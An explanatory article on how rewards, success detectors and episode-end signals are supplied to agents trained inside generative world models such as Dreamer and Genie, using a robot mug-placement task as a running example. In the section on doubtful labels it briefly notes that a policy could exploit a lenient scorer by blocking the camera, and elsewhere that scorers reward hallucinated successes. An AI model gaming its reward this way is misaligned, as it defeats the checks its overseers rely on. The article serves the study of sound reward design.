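# Rewards and success detection for agents trained in generated worlds

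## What a generated world gives an agent and what it leaves out

A generative world model is a learned model that generates the next observations from past observations and an action. Given a stream of actions, it produces something close to an interactive video, in which a robot arm moves as commanded or a game character turns when the player presses a key. Researchers use such models to train AI agents because an attempt inside the model takes only computation, breaks nothing and requires no cleanup. In an early success in 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a learned model for a task in VizDoom, a research platform based on the game Doom. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the controller then worked in the real game without further training.

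An agent learns little from practice without a score. Most video-generating world models show what happens next, but don't output whether the agent has completed its task or whether the attempt is over. Anyone who trains an agent inside one has to get both signals from somewhere else, and the agent can learn nothing better than what those signals reward.

### Learning to put a mug on a plate

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trying actions and receiving a score. For example, a robot arm at a table with a mug and a plate might be given the instruction "put the mug on the plate". At each step the robot receives an observation, here a camera image, and responds with an action, such as moving the arm slightly or closing the gripper. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. In current robotics it is often a vision-language-action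 (VLA) policy, a neural network that maps camera images and a language instruction to actions. After each action the camera takes a new image of the slightly changed scene, and the cycle repeats until the attempt, called an episode, ends.

The reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) uses the simplest version, in which every step has a reward of 0 except the last, which has a reward of 1 if the robot has met the goal and 0 if it has not. The episode lasts at most a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. A policy's value, meaning its expected total reward, is then its success rate, so a policy that gets a mug onto a plate in seven attempts out of ten has a value of 0.7. But if a policy never succeeds, its rewards give no hint about what to change, so some designers also reward progress, such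 as lifting the mug.

Many algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives after *t* steps by γ to the power *t*, where γ, the discount, is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 for getting the mug onto the plate is worth about 0.61 after 50 steps and about 0.37 after 100, so the quicker policy scores higher.

When an episode ends affects what the robot learns. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the mug stands on the plate. If the episode stops at the first such step, the total reward for success is 1. If it continues indefinitely, the discounted rewards add up to 100, most of it for standing still. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the ending in the discount by writing it as γ × (1 − done), where "done" is 1 when the episode ends and 0 otherwise. The discount is then zero at the end, so no later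 reward counts. An end signal that comes too early therefore removes reward the robot was about to earn, while one that comes too late keeps rewarding finished work or gives the robot time to knock the mug off again.

### Why a simulator can check and a generated video cannot

A physics simulator or game engine makes rewards and success easy to compute because it already stores the state of the world. If the task is to put a mug on a plate, the program has the coordinates of both objects in memory and uses them to draw the camera image. A few lines of code can test whether the base of the mug lies within the rim of the plate, at the height of the plate's surface, with the gripper open. If so, the program returns a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

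A generative world model has no such table of objects. It has learned from recordings which images tend to follow given images and actions, and it outputs pixels that look like, for example, a mug on a plate. It provides no reward, no termination signal, and no state from which code could compute either. Quevedo and colleagues call the lack of a reward function one of the major bottlenecks in using video generation as a simulator. In software simulators, they note, the relative locations of objects are enough to compute a reward.

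A physics engine has an advantage over a generated world because it gives the positions of objects. Once someone has written down a goal for where a mug should be, a program can test it against the mug's position. The engine has no information about the goal itself, and neither does a real kitchen. The Decoder reports the same of Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind, whose simulation has no information about the agent's goals and responds only to its actions.

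In *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) treat a video as a partial and lossy view of a hidden world. It is partial because the camera sees only some of what is there, and lossy because different states of the world can produce indistinguishable images. A mug resting on the plate may well look the same as one held two millimetres above it or, if the camera is low, one standing just behind it.

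Whether a task succeeded has a true answer in a recorded video, even if the camera missed it, but may not in a generated one. Wu and colleagues distinguish temporal coherence, where neighbouring frames agree, from world consistency, where some possible course of events could have produced the whole sequence. If a mug passes behind the robot's arm and comes out as a bowl, the video can be smooth from frame to frame even though no possible course of events could have produced it. The question of whether the mug reached the plate may then have no true answer, but the reward must still be a number.

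A few models return more than images. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a world model that also produces explicit 3D reconstructions. A program might use these to measure where the mug is, but someone would still have to decide what counts as "on".

### Codes or frames

In one tradition, world models have always predicted rewards. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that research on reinforcement learning often defines a world model narrowly, as a learned transition function coupled with a reward predictor, while the wider literature uses the name for general-purpose simulators. These two uses of the term correspond loosely to a technical difference in what the model predicts.

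A latent world model compresses each observation into a compact code, a list of numbers, and predicts the next code. The best-known family is Dreamer, which by now extends to Dreamer 4. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the trainable parts of a Dreamer model:

- a sequence network that carries memory from step to step
- an encoder that turns observations into codes
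- a dynamics predictor that guesses the next code without seeing the next observation
- a reward predictor
- a continuation predictor, which gives the probability that the episode has not ended
- a decoder that turns codes back into observations

With these parts, the agent can practise on an imagined rollout, a sequence of actions and predicted observations or codes, and collect predicted rewards. However, the reward predictor has to learn from past episodes that someone or something has already scored. The predictor is also optional. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents the reward and continuation models as extensions that Dreamer makes to a generic latent model. The recent latent system for robot control in *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) predicts codes without reconstructing pixels. It raised success on contact-rich visual planning tasks to 89.7%, from 28.6% for earlier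 models of its type.

A video world model predicts frames, or compressed versions of them that are used only to decode into frames. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's current model, a real-time interactive simulation with sound, in October 2026. In November, NVIDIA (2026) released open Cosmos 3 models for interactive world simulation.

Such models lack a reward partly because they learn from ordinary video, which doesn't come with scores. It does show how objects move without anyone having to label it, which is why these models cover so many scenes. There is also a case for leaving the reward out on purpose. Quevedo and colleagues argue that there are many tasks and policies but only one physical world, so a single world model could in principle serve them all. On that view, the mug's reward belongs to the mug task, and building it into the model would only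 make the model less general. The argument is sound, but someone still has to specify the reward outside the model, which takes just as much work.

For scoring, the weaknesses of current video models matter more than their realism. The product page for Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* suggests using generated worlds to teach new skills to agents like the one in Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), which acts in 3D games. The same page lists several limits. Objects can shift or drift over time, interaction lasts a few minutes, and text is often legible only when it was supplied in the description of the world. A task involving a mug is hard to score if the mug drifts, and an on-screen score counter in a generated game may be unreadable.

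### From the instruction to the policy update

*World-VLA-Loop* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a video world model, states that practitioners need a reward signal as well as a visual environment. They can get this signal in four ways.

Researchers can add a small extra output, called a head, to the world model so that it predicts the reward along with the next frame or code. Dreamer does this, and so does *World-VLA-Loop*, whose video model learns from frames and rewards jointly. They can also train a separate classifier on labelled attempts to act as a success detector, which is a reward model that outputs yes or no. *Dream to Remember* (2026) uses one small network per task, which takes the latent code and predicts whether the task is complete. Its positive examples are states after completion, and its negative examples are a sample of the other states. A third option is to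 ask a general vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. Quevedo and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a selection of generated frames and the task description and asked whether the robot had succeeded. Finally, researchers can use code to check for success. They first extract explicit facts from the generated world, such as the positions of the mug and the plate, which are called a state readout, and then run the kind of test a simulator would run.

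*Dream to Remember* uses two sources of reward. When the robot learns a task in the benchmark's environment, the reward is the benchmark's success signal. The world model has no such signal, so a classifier gives a reward of 1 for each step it labels as complete. The rollout stops once the classifier's confidence passes 0.90, partly so that the policy cannot keep collecting reward after the task is done.

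The steps are much the same for any reward source. A person states the task and decides what counts as success. The world model starts from an image of the table. The policy picks an action, the model generates what follows, and this repeats until the end signal or the horizon. The reward source scores the rollout, and a learning algorithm then changes the policy to make well-scored behaviour more likely.

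For that last step, *World-VLA-Loop* uses GRPO, an algorithm that compares attempts within a group. Suppose the robot makes eight imagined attempts from the same starting image, and two of them put the mug on the plate. The average score is 0.25, so the two successes are 0.75 above it and the six failures are 0.25 below, and the update shifts the policy towards the successes. If the scorer also wrongly passes one of the failures, in which the mug ended up beside the plate, the average rises to 0.375 and all three passed attempts are 0.625 above it. The update then pushes the policy towards the bad attempt as strongly as towards the good ones, because the algorithm uses only the scores.

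### When the world is wrong and when the scorer is wrong

The notation of Quevedo and colleagues shows where such mistakes can enter. Slightly simplified, the true value of a policy π for a goal *g* is

$$\rho(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(s_H, g)], \quad \text{with states that follow the real dynamics } T,$$

and the value computed in the world model is

$$\hat{\rho}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\hat{R}(o_0, \ldots, o_H, g)], \quad \text{with frames that follow the learned dynamics } \hat{T}.$$

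Here *s* is the state of the world, *o* is an observation, *H* is the last step and 𝔼 is the average over many attempts. The hats mark learned substitutes, one for the way the world responds to actions and one for the test of success, which now has to work from frames instead of the state.

Dynamics error is the difference between what the world model generates and what the real environment would do. If a gripper closes a centimetre short of a mug, the real mug stays where it is, but a world model that has mostly seen successful grasps may generate a hallucinated success, in which the mug rises with the gripper and settles on the plate. A scorer that marks this as a success has judged the frames correctly, so a better scorer would not help. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* suggests judging such error by its effect on planning rather than by statistical fit. A tablecloth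 in the wrong shade makes thousands of pixels wrong without affecting the grasp, whereas a few wrong pixels between the gripper and the handle decide whether it appears to succeed.

Reward error is the difference between the score given and the score the task definition calls for on the same observations. For example, the world model may correctly show a mug standing behind a plate, but the scorer judges the mug to be on the plate. General VLMs are prone to this error, and *World Model Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that their raw rewards can be noisy and inconsistent, especially on ambiguous visual tasks. The task definition must also specify how to treat doubtful cases. Otherwise, if the frames don't show whether the mug touches the plate, there is no correct score to compare with.

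A world model can show a success that would not happen in reality, and a scorer can mistake a failure for a success. Both errors put a reward of 1 in the training data, but the first calls for a better world model and the second for a better scorer. Errors in the two can also cancel out. If the world model generates a false success and the scorer marks it as a failure, the robot receives the correct score by luck, and fixing only the scorer would make training worse. One can bound the combined effect by making assumptions about the size of each error, but that requires measuring them separately.

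Quevedo and colleagues tested the dynamics and the reward separately. To test the dynamics, they fed the same actions to the world model and the original environment and compared the two videos pixel by pixel, including a comparison of the robot's arm alone. To test the reward, they showed GPT-4o videos with known outcomes from the LIBERO simulator and from real robots, and found that it rarely judged a failed attempt successful. When they combined the two to evaluate whole policies, the world model ranked the policies correctly, but it undervalued actions like those in its training data and overvalued unfamiliar ones. It reproduced arm movements well but had difficulty with realistic contact with objects.

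GPT-4o's low rate of false passes suggests that the overvaluation is more likely to come from the world model's dynamics than from the scoring. But the test videos were not generated, so scoring errors could still contribute. The overestimates are worrying because training leads a policy to try actions that are less common in the world model's training data, which is where this model's estimates were too high.

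*Dream to Remember* also tested a world model called A2World and judged its dynamics too inaccurate for optimising a policy inside it. The project therefore trained no reward model for A2World and ran its imagined rollouts to a fixed length.

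## Stating the task and labelling success by hand

Identifying a wrong score requires knowing the right one. The instruction "put the mug on the plate" isn't enough to determine the right score, because it doesn't specify a starting point, a deadline or what counts as "on". For SIMA 2, Google DeepMind defined each training task as an initial game state, a text instruction and a verification function, which tests whether the agent has carried out the instruction. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, adds constraints on how the robot does the task. For example, a robot that has to lift a jelly and put it back fails if it damages the jelly at any point. A usable definition also needs a time limit and a rule for how long success must last.

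Some instructions ask for a change, so scoring them requires knowing the start state. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot told to lower the heat of a kettle. The robot turned the knob up, but the knob stayed within the range that counts as low heat, so the simulator's coded check passed the attempt. Only comparing the images from before and after shows the failure.

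### When is the mug on the plate?

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) counts a placement as successful only if the object rests stably on the target, the robot no longer grasps it and, if the target is a plate, the robot has not knocked the plate over. *MolmoB0T* (2026) instead requires the receptacle to support at least half of the object's weight. A mug hanging from the gripper fails both tests, but a mug standing on a plate with the robot's fingers still around the handle fails only the first. The weight test alone does not require the policy to let go, so anyone who needs the robot free for its next task should require release as well.

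Neither rule requires the mug to be upright. In a coffee machine task that Lyu and colleagues examined, the coded check accepted a mug lying on its side near the dispenser, but people rejected it. Most people would take it for granted that the mug should be upright, so this requirement is easy to leave out of a written condition.

If the robot's arm hides the mug in the last frames, a labeller can't see whether the mug is standing on the plate. Researchers treat such cases differently. *F4R* (2026) counts the outcome as a failure unless the robot has clearly met the condition. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, drop real rollouts from their benchmark if the outcome is still unclear after a person has checked it. *RoboGaze* (2026), which diagnoses generated robot videos, has 30 types of failure, including three for cases where the frames don't show enough to judge the outcome.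 For training, counting doubt as failure is probably the safest choice, since a policy then gains nothing by blocking the camera, though it penalises some good placements. More cameras reduce the problem. Lyu and colleagues use three views, partly so that a gripper in front of a placed object doesn't look like an unfinished release.

The mug might also tip over a second after the robot lets go. *SOLE-R1* (2026) would still count this as a success, because the condition only has to be met at one step. *DexUMI* (2025) also passes an attempt to put a cube into a cup even if the cup then falls over. *F4R* requires the goal to hold at the end of the episode and the object to stay stable after release, so a toppled mug fails. A common compromise is to require a short hold, such as the ten consecutive steps, or about one second, in *World Models for Learning Dexterous Hand-Object Interactions from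 Human Videos* (2025).

A success test with a badly chosen time window can reject good attempts. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) studied a robot that passes a cube from one hand to the other. Its strict test required the receiving hand to hold the cube cleanly for half a second, normally within two seconds of the first success. For one policy, 183 successes failed this test, but in 120 of them the receiving hand still held the cube ten seconds later. Many of these handovers were slow but complete.

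A long hold has another drawback in a generated world. The world model has to generate more video, and objects in current models can drift without being touched. If the mug slides off the plate after five seconds, the world model may have caused it. A hold of one or two seconds is therefore easier to justify than one of ten.

With these choices made, a definition of the mug task might read:

- Start: the mug stands on the table to the left of the plate, and the gripper is empty.
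- Instruction: "put the mug on the plate".
- Success: the mug stands upright with its base inside the rim, the gripper is open and clear of it, and the plate is roughly where it began.
- Time limit: 100 steps.
- Hold: the success condition stays true for ten consecutive steps.
- Doubt: if the frames don't show whether the condition is true, the attempt fails.

A simulator lets researchers define words like "clear" exactly. *SafeManip* (2026) counts an object as settled only if, among other conditions, it moves at less than 5 centimetres per second relative to its support and the gripper is more than 1 centimetre away. A person watching a video has to judge the speed and distance by eye.

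### Finding tasks that an agent can do

An agent also needs many start states, each with a task that is possible from there. If a task is impossible, all eight attempts in a GRPO group fail and get the same score, so the policy learns nothing from them and the computation is wasted.

To collect tasks for SIMA 2, Google DeepMind placed paid participants in random game states and asked them to explore and suggest several things a player could do from there. The team then ran its verification functions over recordings of people playing. Wherever a function detected a completed goal, the team paired that goal with a nearby game state to make another task. Finally, it kept only the tasks that a person could finish within a set time.

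Passing the last filter shows that a task is possible, but whether a task passes depends on the time limit. In SIMA 2's evaluations, some limits were as short as three seconds, and experienced players often ran out of time because of inattention, network delay or fiddly controls. A tight limit can discard tasks that an agent with faster reactions could do. The team later had a Gemini model propose tasks.

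A task should be possible, and it should also require the policy to use the instruction. If the table holds only one mug and one plate, a policy can succeed while ignoring the instruction. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the same start state with different instructions, each naming a different object. Across ten robot policies, the robot went for the named object under every instruction on only 3.9% of 1,000 start states. Choosing an object without reading the instruction would have scored 16%. An agent built on GPT-6 reached 88%, so the instructions were clear enough to follow. The start states for the mug task should therefore include a bowl and a second mug, and some instructions should ask for those.

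### Asking people whether it worked

The quickest way to label an attempt is to show someone the final frame and ask whether the mug is on the plate. The final frame is enough for many placement tasks, but it doesn't show whether the robot dropped the mug on the way or, in the kettle task, which way the knob turned. Labelling the whole video covers these cases but takes longer. In *F4R*, the person scoring the videos didn't know which method had produced each one, which guards against favouring the researchers' own method.

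In a side-by-side comparison, a person sees two attempts and picks the better one. This works even when both fail, since a mug left beside the plate is better than a mug on the floor. But the better attempt may still have failed, so comparisons alone can't determine when to give a reward of 1. Google DeepMind collected both yes-or-no ratings and comparisons for SIMA 2. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes reward sketching, in which a person watches a recording and draws a curve between 0 and 1 showing progress on the task at each moment.

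People don't always agree, so for the SIMA 2 tasks that needed human evaluation the team collected five independent ratings per video. Suppose each rater is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority of five is right whenever at least three are right, which has a probability of

$$0.85^5 + 5(0.85^4)(0.15) + 10(0.85^3)(0.15^2) \approx 0.444 + 0.392 + 0.138 \approx 0.97.$$

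Five raters cut the error rate from 15% to about 3%. Three raters would cut it to about 6%.

But raters who watch the same video tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 10% of the videos, the camera angle makes a mug behind the plate look as if it is on the plate, and every rater is fooled. If each rater is right on 94.4% of the remaining videos, individual accuracy is still 85%, but the majority of five is now right only about 90% of the time. Adding more raters can't raise that above 90%, because they would all be wrong about the same tenth of the videos, so adding a second camera would help more.

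Some disagreement comes from the task definition instead. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) examined disputed labels for generated videos and found that many of the disputes were about a threshold, such as how dark a room must be before the lights count as off. Others were about whether a small glitch in the physics was serious enough to fail the video. Writing the threshold down removes the dispute, whereas a vote only shows which reading is more popular.

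### People as judges of generated rollouts

A generated video may show a hallucinated success, so labelling it raises a second question. Wan and colleagues ask whether the generated rollout ends in the same success or failure as the real attempt would have.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tested how well human scores of generated rollouts predict real performance. They fine-tuned Google's Veo 2 video generator on robot recordings to predict the views from four cameras, given a starting image and a sequence of robot poses. Eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy attempted five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each generated rollout lasted eight seconds, and human evaluators marked it a success or failure. The team ran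 more than 1,600 trials on real robots for comparison across all its experiments.

The scores ranked the eight policies accurately and correlated strongly with real success rates, but they were lower than the real rates. The team then edited the starting images to change the background, add small or large toys as distractions, or swap in an unfamiliar object to handle, and rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For the strongest policy, the predicted and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86. The mean maximum rank violation was 0.06, or about six percentage points. This is the average, over all conditions, of the largest real difference in success rate between a condition and any other that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it. These figures come from only a handful of conditions, and when the team compared policies on unfamiliar objects,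 all the policies did so badly that it was hard to tell them apart.

Ranking policies is easier than scoring single attempts, because errors can cancel in an average. In *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026), a world model replayed the recorded actions from 105 real episodes by seven policies, and annotators labelled the generated videos. The videos reproduced a third of the real successes, and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, was 63.02%. Those percentages fit 9 real successes, 3 of which reappeared in the generated videos, and 96 real failures, 7 of which became successes. If those counts are right, the videos showed 10 successes, close to the real total of 9, but only 3 of the 10 matched real successes. A policy trained on these labels would learn from more false successes than true ones, even if the annotators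 labelled every video correctly.

The bias can also be the opposite of the one in the Veo test. In *DreamTrue* (2026), people labelled generated rollouts for 240 action sequences whose true outcomes were known from a physics simulator. The baseline world model often showed completed tasks after failed grasps, and its success rates were off by an average of 12.92 percentage points. Further training to make the model follow the robot's actions more faithfully cut the average error to 7.08 points.

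Ma and colleagues had annotators compare generated rollouts with the real outcome and score them from 0 to 3. A rollout with the right outcome gets 3 if the video is faithful and 2 if it is flawed. A rollout with the wrong outcome gets at most 1, however realistic it looks. Three people scored each rollout, and a senior annotator made spot checks. This method catches hallucinated successes, but it needs a real run of the same attempt, which isn't available when a policy trains inside a world model.

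### What the labels are good for

Human labels can be used to train an automatic scorer. Ma and colleagues used theirs to fine-tune a vision-language model, which then gave exactly the same score as people on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos. Labels can also help adjust an existing scorer. Google DeepMind changed the prompt of SIMA 2's automatic scorer to fit human preferences. A third use is to test a scorer. Lyu and colleagues compared the coded checks in RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, with human labels on 6,500 rollouts and found that the two agreed on only 69.09%. The checks both passed failures and rejected successes, so even code with full access to the simulator's state needs to be tested against human labels.

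Labelling every training rollout by hand would take too long. Ma and colleagues cite a figure of 100 human hours to evaluate 2,500 real robot rollouts, or 2.4 minutes each. Nobody has to reset the table between generated rollouts, but someone still has to watch them. If a rater needs 20 seconds to view and judge an eight-second clip, collecting five ratings for each of 10,000 rollouts takes about 278 hours. The policy can't update until the scores arrive, so the computers would sit idle for most of that time. Labelling a large batch in advance doesn't solve this, because each update changes how the policy behaves and produces new rollouts that need scoring.

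## Predicting reward and episode end inside the world model

A network trained on labelled recordings can score new attempts without a person watching. The most direct option is to put that network inside the world model. At each imagined step, the model then outputs a reward and the probability that the episode continues, along with the next frame or code.

### From logged episodes to imagined scores

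*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard form of this method. Its agent, DreamerV3, logs its past episodes. Each step in the log contains an observation, an action, the reward from the environment and a flag that is 1 if the episode continued and 0 if it ended.

During training, the encoder's code for the logged observation and the sequence network's memory of earlier steps together form the model's state. From this state, the reward head predicts the reward, the continuation predictor predicts the flag and the decoder reconstructs the observation. The loss for these predictions is

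$$-\ln p(x_t \mid s_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid s_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid s_t),$$

where *s* is the state, *x* the observation, *r* the reward and *c* the flag at step *t*. Each term is small when the model gives a high probability to what the log contains. Further terms train the dynamics predictor.

The continuation predictor outputs a single probability. The reward head has a more elaborate output because rewards differ so much in size. One game may pay 0.1 per step and another 1,000 for a win, and with an ordinary squared error such large targets can make training diverge. DreamerV3 instead uses what Hafner and colleagues call a symexp two-hot output. The head spreads probability over a fixed row of bins, and its prediction is the average of the bin positions, weighted by those probabilities. The positions come from applying

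$$\text{symexp}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,(e^{|x|} - 1)$$

to evenly spaced numbers from −20 to 20. The bins therefore lie close together near zero and reach out to about 485 million on either side.

A two-hot training target splits its weight between the two bins nearest the true reward. For example, if there is a bin at sign(n)(e^|n| − 1) for each whole number n from −20 to 20, a reward of 1 falls between the bins at 0 and 1.72. The target puts a weight of 0.42 on the first and 0.58 on the second, which averages to 1. Since the head learns to match this target, a large reward doesn't cause a larger update than a small one. The head's output weights start at zero, because a randomly initialised head can predict large rewards that delay learning.

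An imagined rollout starts from a state in the log. The two heads read each state that the model predicts, and the model generates no images. A rollout lasts only 16 steps and many tasks take longer, so a further network, the critic, estimates the discounted reward still to come. DreamerV3 combines the predicted rewards and the critic's estimates in the λ-return:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\big)$$

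Here *r* is the predicted reward, γ is the discount (0.997 in DreamerV3), *c* is the predicted probability of continuing, *v* is the critic's estimate and *R*ₜ₊₁ is the return from the next step. λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to rely on the rest of the rollout. At 0, the return uses one predicted reward and then the critic. At 1, it adds up every predicted reward and uses the critic only at the last step, where the return equals the critic's estimate.

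The agent computes the returns backwards. Suppose the mug reaches the plate at step 3, with a predicted reward of 1 and a continuation probability of 0. The return at step 3 is 1, because the zero removes everything that follows. At step 2 the reward is 0 and the episode continues. If the critic's estimate is 0.6 and λ is 0.95, the return is 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 1), or about 0.98. This is well above the critic's estimate, so the update makes the action at step 2 more likely.

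### Small errors in the continuation probability

The continuation probabilities multiply, so a small error repeated at every step compounds. If an episode is certain to continue but the predictor outputs 0.99 each time, the error acts as a second discount and reduces the weight of a reward 100 steps away to about 0.37. DreamerV3's own discount would reduce it to 0.74, and the two together reduce it to 0.27. Although DreamerV3 imagines only 16 steps at a time, the critic learns from returns that contain the same error, so its value estimates are also wrong over longer horizons. The policy then favours quick rewards over larger, later ones.

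A missed ending has the opposite effect. If a game character walks into lava and the predictor gives a 0.9 probability that the episode continues, the treasure on the far side still counts for 90% of its value, so the policy can learn to walk through lava.

An accurate continuation predictor helps only if the scoring rule uses it properly. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, studied DreamerV3 agents that learn a series of small grid puzzles and forget the earlier ones. To refresh old skills, the agent imagined rollouts of past tasks, scored them and imitated the top quarter. In one task the agent had to pass through a gap in a wall of lava, which took about ten steps, while rollouts lasted fifteen. The continuation predictor recognised endings almost perfectly, but the scoring rule still counted rewards and critic estimates from the steps after an ending. The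 ranking was therefore close to random, and in 10% to 38% of the rollouts chosen for imitation, the agent had walked into the lava.

One fix is to weight each step by the probability of reaching it, which is the product of the earlier continuation probabilities. Nijjer found that on longer tasks this alone reversed the ranking. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so a successful rollout lost the critic's estimate of future reward, while a rollout that wandered kept an optimistic estimate. The final rule ranks any rollout whose weighted predicted reward exceeds 0.3 above all others, and uses the critic only to order rollouts within each group. In three training runs, the share of later evaluations in which the agent still passed the lava task rose from 27%, 19% and 42% to 95%, 100% and 67%.

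### When the log contains few successes

A log may contain thousands of steps for every success, which makes rewards hard to learn. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) explains why a reward head trained with squared error may ignore them. If the true reward is 1 at step 40 and the head predicts it at step 41, the head is wrong by 1 at both steps, for a total error of 2. Predicting zero at every step gives a total error of only 1, so a head that can't identify the exact step does better by never predicting success.

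Lee and colleagues found that DreamerV3's reward head also missed most of the rewards in Crafter, a simple 2D survival game, even though it isn't trained with squared error. In a robot simulation with several tasks in a row, the reward head didn't reliably detect completion of the second task, and the policy got stuck after the first. Smoothing each reward over neighbouring steps let the head predict most rewards and improved the policies on three robot and machine-control tasks. But in Crafter, the two smoothing methods that moved some reward to before the event made the policy worse. Lee and colleagues suspect the head had begun to predict rewards the agent never went on to earn. Training the head on more sequences with rewards also helped, but less than smoothing.

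Episode endings can be even rarer. In *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) trained policies for the Atari game Boxing from 730 recorded episodes with about 1.03 million steps, so one step in 1,410 was an ending. A predictor that never predicted an ending would be right on 99.93% of these steps. To keep their model from learning to do this, the team gave each ending 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary step in training.

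That weighting distorts the probabilities. In a state where the true chance of ending is 1 in 1,410, a predictor trained this way would output about 0.41. The predicted chance of continuing for ten steps would then be about half a percent, so the policy would ignore almost all later reward. The team therefore rescaled the outputs on separate episodes and accepted a predictor only if, among other checks, its average predicted rate of endings was between a quarter and four times the real rate. Reweighting rare endings calls for a step like this because the λ-return uses the probabilities themselves.

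For the game Flappy Bird, the same team instead collected more endings. It chose 3,489 of its 8,289 episodes to show collisions. Every episode also ended with 24 frozen frames labelled as over, which gave the predictor examples of what follows an ending. With this data, the predictor needed no extra weighting.

### Accurate on real frames, wrong on imagined ones

A head usually learns from states that include a real observation, but during practice it receives states that the world model has predicted. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) separates the head's own error from the error caused by drift in its input. Testing the head on recorded episodes measures only the head's own error.

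In the Flappy Bird experiment, for example, Li, Park and colleagues compared their world model, which predicts a range of possible next states, with two that predict a single one. On the real frame just before a collision, the ending predictors of all three models gave a probability of death of at least 0.99. After six imagined steps with the same actions, their model still gave 0.97, but the other two gave 0.07 and 0.05. The states predicted by the single-state models no longer contained the information about the collision, so no ending predictor could have recovered it. This is a single collision, but in play those two models never passed more than two pipes, while the team's model passed 100 in all ten games.

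In Boxing, the team fitted the same kind of head to several world models and first trained each policy to imitate recorded play. Further training inside their own world model raised the average score from about 9 to 77, while training inside LeWM lowered it from about 7 to −35. Since the heads and the training procedure were the same, the difference probably comes mainly from the states the heads took as input.

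One remedy is to train the reward head on imagined states as well. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Perception into Imagination*, had the world model replay recorded actions for 15 steps without new observations, then trained the reward head to predict the recorded rewards from the imagined states. On its own, this changed the average return by +0.57, −4.39 and +2.74 in three maze tasks, and the first change could be due to chance. The results may be mixed because the recorded rewards reflect what really happened, which can differ from what the model imagined. If the recorded robot put the mug on the plate but the imagined one dropped it, this training teaches the head to reward a dropped mug.

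Results were better when the reward head also received an explicit record of where the agent had seen landmarks, updated as the agent moved. Returns then rose by 6.08, 7.00 and 3.74 over a version with neither change. A state can in principle hold facts the camera no longer shows, such as the location of a mug hidden behind the robot's arm, but these gains suggest that DreamerV3's ordinary state loses many of them.

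Another approach is to train several heads and check where they disagree. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) does this for reward and termination on a world model that generates frames, and trains the policy on the average prediction. Disagreement can reveal an unfamiliar state, but agreement is weak evidence if the world model has generated a convincing but false success, because every head receives the same false state.

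### Adding rewards after learning from video

DreamerV3 learned its codes mainly by reconstructing observations. Blocking the reconstruction loss from shaping the codes hurt performance more than blocking the reward and value losses. This suggested that a world model could learn from video first and add a reward head later. Dreamer 4 does this in the video game Minecraft (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*).

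The data are 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with video, mouse and keyboard actions, and annotations of events such as crafting an item. In the first phase, the world model learns to predict video from past frames and actions, with no rewards. In the second, the team adds a policy head and a reward head and trains them on the recordings. In the third, the team trains the policy on imagined rollouts that the reward head scores. The agent never interacts with the real game during training.

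The reward head covers 20 tasks, including mining a log, placing a furnace and crafting an iron pickaxe. The team took the rewards from the event annotations, so a step gets a reward of 1 when the recording shows that the player completed the task and 0 otherwise. The head uses the same two-hot output as DreamerV3 and predicts the rewards for the current step and the next eight. The paper describes no learned continuation predictor. In its version of the λ-return, *c* marks non-terminal states.

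A single reward head can serve 20 tasks because it receives the task as an input. The world model is a transformer, a network that represents each moment as a set of vectors called tokens. For the second phase, the team added agent tokens, which carry the task and feed the policy and reward heads. Agent tokens can use information from all the other tokens, but no other token can use information from them. Without this rule, the model could use the task to predict the next frame. Recordings labelled "mine a diamond" tend to contain diamonds, so the model might learn to generate one whenever that was the task, even if the agent had dug in the wrong place.

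The choice of training clips creates a similar risk. Successes are rare, so in the second phase half of the clips show the player completing a task, and the other half are a uniform sample. If the video model learned from both halves, it would train on far more successes than ordinary play contains and might generate them too readily. The team therefore trained frame prediction only on the uniform half, to avoid what the paper calls "optimistic generations". The same separation is advisable whenever successes are oversampled to train a reward head.

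The team tested the agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes of the real game, each in a new random world. A fixed sequence of tasks guided the agent from collecting logs to mining diamonds. The table compares the policy that only imitated the recordings with the same policy after practice inside the world model.

| Item obtained | Imitation only | After imagined practice |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.6% | 99.1% |
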